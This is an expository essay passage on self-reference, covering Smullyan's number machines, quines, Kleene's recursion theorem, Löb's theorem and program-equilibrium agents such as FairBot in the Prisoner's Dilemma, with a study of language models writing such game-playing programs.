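For example, in one of the 1957 paper's numberings, if an expression has the number x, its norm has the number (x + 1) · 10ˣ − 1. This is x followed by x nines, so the expression numbered 7 has a norm numbered 79,999,999. Adding a quotation to a string is now a calculation, but it uses powers of ten, which a language with only addition and multiplication has to define. Earlier proofs did such work with prime factorisation and the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about remainders on division. *Theory of Formal Systems*, Smullyan's thesis in book form,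 avoids both, as he explains in a passage quoted in *Raymond Smullyan 1919–2017* (2017). Kurahashi and Tominaga's arithmetical language doesn't supply such definitions, since it assumes that arithmetic already has a function for applying a formula to its own code.

Still, "in no sense" goes too far. The puzzles prove a conditional theorem: if a system proves only truths and can name its provable sentences, negate, and apply a predicate to itself, then there is a truth it cannot prove. The argument is complete and applies unchanged to arithmetic, provided that arithmetic meets the conditions. Checking that it does is a separate and lengthy task. The conditions also partly answer the complaint about scope, because they specify which systems the theorem covers. *Fixed points and self-reference* (Smullyan, 1984) uses a single abstract construction of this kind to derive both Gödel's diagonal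 argument and a generalised recursion theorem, which is a result about programs.

Another drawback of the simplification is that all these versions assume the system proves only truths, whereas J. Barkley Rosser's later form of Gödel's theorem assumes only that the system is consistent. Kurahashi and Tominaga conclude that the 2013 framework explains the essence of Tarski's proof reasonably well but is too simple for a more detailed study of Gödel's first theorem.

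### Mortal and immortal numbers

Near the end of the book, McCulloch starts feeding his machines their own outputs. He calls a starting number *mortal* if this eventually leads to a number that the machine does not accept, and *immortal* otherwise. On the original machine, 27 is mortal because it produces 7, which the machine does not accept. But 323 is immortal, and so are numbers that produce each other, such as 3223 and 23223, or 43243 and 34234 on the second machine.

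Some immortal numbers never enter a cycle. On the original machine, 3232 produces 32232, which leads in two steps to 322232, then in three more to 3222232, and so on, with one more 2 each time. Esolang gives an example on the second machine that grows much faster. There, 3235 produces 35235, which produces 353523535. The next three outputs have 69, 15,445 and 1,011,111,253 digits.

To prove that such a number is immortal, Smullyan looks for a class of numbers in which every member produces another member. For 3235, we can use the numbers made of two or more blocks of 3s and 5s, separated by single 2s, with at least one 3 in every block. The machine removes the first block and the 2 after it, then copies the rest. Repeating joins the blocks where two copies meet, and the joined block still contains a 3. Taking the associate puts a 2 between the copies instead. Since the removed block contained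 a 3, the output has at least two blocks, so it is in the class again and the process never stops.

McCulloch would like a mechanical test for whether a number is mortal or immortal. A friend of his has a universal machine, which can do whatever any number machine can do. Its 25 rules include the original two. McCulloch hopes to find a number H such that, for every X the machine accepts, HX is immortal if X is mortal and mortal if X is immortal. He could then run X on one machine and HX on another. Exactly one of them would stop, which would tell him whether X was mortal.

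Fergusson sees at once that no such H exists. By McCulloch's law, X = 32H3 produces HX. The process that starts from X continues through HX, so X and HX are either both mortal or both immortal, and H fails for this X. The argument works on any machine that obeys McCulloch's law. Smullyan links it to the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops. No program can solve this problem in general.

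The last chapter extends the point to the whole of mathematics. It lists all machines that print numbers as M₁, M₂ and so on, with a universal machine U that prints x\*y exactly when machine x prints y. The machines are numbered so that machine 2a prints x exactly when machine a prints x\*x. If x is 2a, then machine a prints 2a\*2a exactly when machine 2a prints 2a, which is exactly when U prints 2a\*2a. So no machine can print exactly the numbers that U does not print. If there were a mechanical way to tell which statements follow from which axioms, such a machine would exist, so there is no such mechanical way.

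This does not settle the matter for McCulloch's second machine, which has only four rules. Fergusson's argument rules out a test that puts some H in front of the input, but not every possible algorithm. As Esolang notes, any number that contains a digit other than 2, 3, 4 or 5 is mortal. To see why, suppose we call such a digit foreign and count the digits before the first foreign digit and after the last one. If a foreign digit comes before the first 2, the machine stops. Otherwise it removes at least that 2 from the front, which lowers the count, and reversing or copying the rest does not raise it again. The count cannot fall forever, so the process ends. For numbers made only of 2s, 3s, 4s and 5s, the Esolang contributor b_jonas has asked for a proof that an algorithm can or cannot decide mortality, and the entry gives none.

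## Programs that print themselves and agents that read their own code

A *quine* is a program that takes no input and prints exactly its own source code. This one is in Python, a widely used programming language:

```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

The program first stores the text between the quotation marks under the name `s`. Then `s%s` inserts a copy of that text into itself at the gap marked `%r`. Python puts quotation marks around the copy and shortens the `%%` in the original text to `%`. The result is the whole program, which `print` then prints.

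Each part has a counterpart in 323, and Python's interpreter corresponds to McCulloch's machine:

| | 323 | The Python quine |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted text | the last 3 | `s=%r;print(s%%s)` |
| Quotation mark | the 2 | the marks around the text |
| Instruction to copy | the first 3 | `print(s%s)` |
| Join | the quotation comes after the plain copy | the quotation goes inside the plain copy, at `%r` |

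The joins differ because Python needs code on both sides of the quotation: `s=` before it and the `print` command after it.

Programs that print themselves are called quines, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. His version of the liar paradox puts a quotation of the phrase "yields falsehood when appended to its own quotation" in front of the phrase itself. Yanofsky discusses this version in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*.

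### One description, used twice

A program that contains a full description of itself would seem to need a description of that description, and so on forever. John von Neumann dealt with this problem in the late 1940s, when he asked how a machine could build a copy of itself from a supply of parts. As Zhang, Yuan and Zhang explain in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (2026), his answer was a machine with a tape that holds a description.

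The tape describes the machine but not itself. The machine first uses the description as instructions to build a second machine. It then copies the tape symbol by symbol, without interpreting it, and attaches the copy to the new machine. This avoids an infinite regress, because the tape can be copied without being described.

The quoted 3 in 323 has the same two uses, since it supplies both the new command and the new quotation. Living cells also use their DNA twice, to make proteins and to make more DNA. *Machine Self-Reference*, a University of Delaware web page, describes a transparent robot that reads its own program in a mirror and copies it onto a board. The copy is outside the robot, so it doesn't have to include a copy of itself.

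But von Neumann's problem was much harder than McCulloch's. As Zhang and colleagues point out, copying a computer file seems trivial only because the operating system does the copying. Likewise, 323 can be so short because the machine already has a rule for forming associates. Von Neumann's automaton had to contain its own copying equipment.

### Kleene's recursion theorem

A program that can rebuild its own source code can do more than print it. It could count the characters, say, or search for a particular word. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 covers all such uses:

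**For every computable function f of two inputs, there is a program e that, given any input y, computes f(e, y).**

Here e is both the program and its text. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) describes f(e, y) as a "blueprint" for what the program should do with its own code. If the blueprint is "return e", the program is a quine.

The proof relies on building an input into a program. Given a program p with two inputs and a text x, we can write a new program s(p, x) that takes y and runs p on x and y. Now let p be the program that, given x and y, computes f(s(x, x), y), and let e be s(p, p). Given y, the program e runs p on p and y, so it computes f(s(p, p), y), which is f(e, y).

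Craig's law, by which M32M3 produces M(M32M3), has the same proof. To see this, suppose the blueprint ignores y and applies a transformation T to the program's code:

| | Kleene's proof | McCulloch's second machine |
|---|---|---|
| Program p with the text x built in | s(p, x) | p2x |
| A text built into itself | s(x, x) | x2x, the associate of x |
| The program p | form s(x, x), then apply T | M3 |
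| The solution | s(p, p) | M32M3 |

So Craig's law is a small recursion theorem, for a language whose programs take no input.

The full theorem covers every computable transformation, whereas McCulloch's machine can only reverse, repeat and take associates. On his original machine, for example, no number produces itself followed by a 2. In Python, a small change to the quine is enough:

```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s+"2")';print(s%s+"2")
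```

A language that can express every computable function must also contain programs that never stop. McCulloch's machine always finishes a single step, because it performs one operation for each digit before the first 2 and then stops. The machine is therefore not universal, but 323 still reproduces itself on it, so self-reproduction does not require a universal computer.

The proof of Kleene's theorem builds a text into a program but never runs that text as code. Many applications of the theorem do need to run it, and *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) notes that they require a language that can interpret its own programs. It also points out that the theorem gives recursion even to Turing machines, which have no built-in way for a program to call itself.

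### Two programs with each other's code

Fergusson's laws give two numbers, each of which produces a chosen transformation of the other. Smullyan's double recursion theorem does the same for programs. For any computable functions f and g, there are programs a and b such that, on input y, a computes f(a, b, y) and b computes g(a, b, y). Each program can therefore use the other's code as well as its own.

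Imamura (2026), in *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem*, applies the version of the theorem for any number of programs to a problem in computer security. Before two servers, A and B, exchange confidential data, each has to check that the other is running the expected code. They can't simply store fingerprints of each other's code in their own, because inserting B's fingerprint into A changes A's fingerprint. Updating A's fingerprint in B then changes B's fingerprint, and the updates never end.

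Imamura's tool avoids this by giving every program the same block of data, which describes the whole group, and a function that rebuilds any member's source code from that block. A can then compute B's fingerprint at run time. Fergusson's solution is less symmetrical because Y = N2X quotes X, while X has to build Y. A practical drawback of the shared block is that changing one program changes all the others.

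### Cooperating with exact copies

Programs that have access to their own code also appear in game theory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In a common version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, so in a single round both defect, although both would score more if they both cooperated.

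The game changes if the players are programs that can read each other's source code. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) gives the name CliqueBot to a program that several earlier researchers had proposed. CliqueBot cooperates if its opponent's source code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. To make the comparison, it rebuilds its own code as a quine does.

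Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 3 points each. Neither player can gain by submitting a different program, because the other player's CliqueBot would then defect, and the player who switched would get at most 1 point.

However, this cooperation fails if the programs differ at all. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of an altered comment, which doesn't change what a program does but still makes the original program defect against the altered copy. A programmer could add a list of acceptable opponents, but Barasz and colleagues object that someone would have to decide in advance which programs belong on it.

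If two programs each run the other's code to see what it will do, each simulation starts another and neither program finishes. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes a remedy in which each program has a small probability of acting without simulating, so the chain eventually stops.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues' FairBot instead looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if there is such a proof in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and defects otherwise. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

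It is less obvious what two FairBots do. Each cooperates if it can prove that the other does, and both mutual cooperation and mutual defection seem consistent with that rule. The sentence PN(PN), which asserts that Smullyan's machine can print it, left a similar question open. For arithmetic, Löb's theorem of 1955 answers it:

**If arithmetic proves "if A is provable, then A", then arithmetic proves A.**

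The proof uses a fixed point, a sentence S that means "if S is provable, then A". Suppose S is provable. Then arithmetic proves both "if S is provable, then A" and that S is provable, so it proves A. By the theorem's assumption, A is then true. So if S is provable, then A, which is what S means. This argument can be carried out within arithmetic, so arithmetic proves S. It therefore also proves that S is provable, and so it proves A.

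Suppose two FairBots, possibly written in different programming languages, play each other. Let A be the statement that both cooperate. If A is provable, each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so each cooperates and A is true. This implication can itself be proved in arithmetic from the code of the two programs. By Löb's theorem, A is therefore provable in arithmetic, and both programs cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit Vladimir Slepnev with first proving this result.

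The argument depends on what the programs do and what they search for, not on how their code is written. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies FairBot with a limit on the length of proofs, and a mirror-image program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects. In the paper's proof system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns every proof into another proof of the same length. Two FairBots cooperate with each other if the limit is high enough, so by symmetry two of the seemingly more generous programs defect against each other.

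The symmetry also means that the two kinds must make opposite moves when they meet. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and the other cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. It is less clear how long the proofs must be for the agents to cooperate, and Levine lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem.

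### Language models as programmers

FairBot's method is hard to use on arbitrary programs. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* describes an open tournament in 2013 in which programs received each other's source code. The top three of the 21 entries ignored that code and acted randomly. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) considers it hopeless in practice to construct formal proofs about programs written by an adversary.

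Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked language models to write the programs. In one experiment, DeepSeek-V3 wrote pairs of Python programs that were supposed to cooperate with similar programs, not just identical ones. It wrote the two programs in each pair independently. Each program received its own source code as an input, so it did not need to reconstruct that code as a quine does.

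The programs played ten matches of 20 rounds and cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

These results do not show that reading the code caused the cooperation. The prompt suggested falling back on strategies such as Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Two Tit-for-Tat programs cooperate throughout a match without looking at any code. A single-round game would have been a better test, because the programs would have had no earlier moves to respond to.

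The paper's main study gives another reason for doubt. The model Kimi-K2 rewrote its programs over ten stages, in ten runs for each pairing. The programs used the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they came to rely on simple strategies that responded to earlier moves.

But the models could often predict what a program would do. When asked whether each of 239 programs would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates, the best model was right 88% of the time, and 84.2% of the time after the researchers scrambled the names in the code.

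### Knowing the code without knowing the result

A program with its own source code has complete information about its instructions, but it may still be unable to predict what they will make it do. Suppose Python had a function called `predict` that took the source code of any program and returned "yes" or "no", according to which word the program would print. Then we could write this:

```
s='s=%r;print("no" if predict(s%%s)=="yes" else "yes")';print("no" if predict(s%s)=="yes" else "yes")
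```

The program rebuilds its source code, passes it to `predict`, and prints "no" if `predict` returns "yes" and "yes" if it returns "no". So `predict` is either wrong about this program or never answers. Running the program inside `predict` doesn't help, because the program would call `predict` on the same code again, and so on without end.

By the recursion theorem, for every computable predictor there is a program that runs the predictor on its own code and does the opposite of what is predicted. If the predictor is meant to tell whether a program will stop, this program runs forever when the prediction is "stops" and stops when the prediction is "runs forever". So no computable predictor can solve Alan Turing's halting problem. Fergusson used the same argument to show that McCulloch's H could not exist.

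Yanofsky fits these arguments into one scheme that applies something to itself and then changes the result with an operation that has no fixed point. Here the operation swaps "yes" and "no", so it leaves neither answer unchanged. In Craig's law, by contrast, every transformation has a number that produces its own transformed version.

Once `predict` has answered, anyone can work out what the program will print, and a different predictor might get it right. But no predictor can be right about every program, including those that consult it. Zhang and colleagues prove the related result that a program able to rewrite itself has no general method for deciding whether a change would be an improvement, even with full access to its own code.

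FairBot is a less contrived example. Against a program that always defects, FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and defects. But Peano arithmetic cannot prove that FairBot will defect, because that would require proving that no proof of cooperation exists. Peano arithmetic would then be proving its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to defect against programs that always cooperate. It cooperates only if it also finds a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. To prove this about FairBot, it uses a stronger system, Peano arithmetic plus an axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. If FairBot searches only for proofs up to a fixed length, Peano arithmetic can prove that the search fails, but that proof may be longer than the limit.
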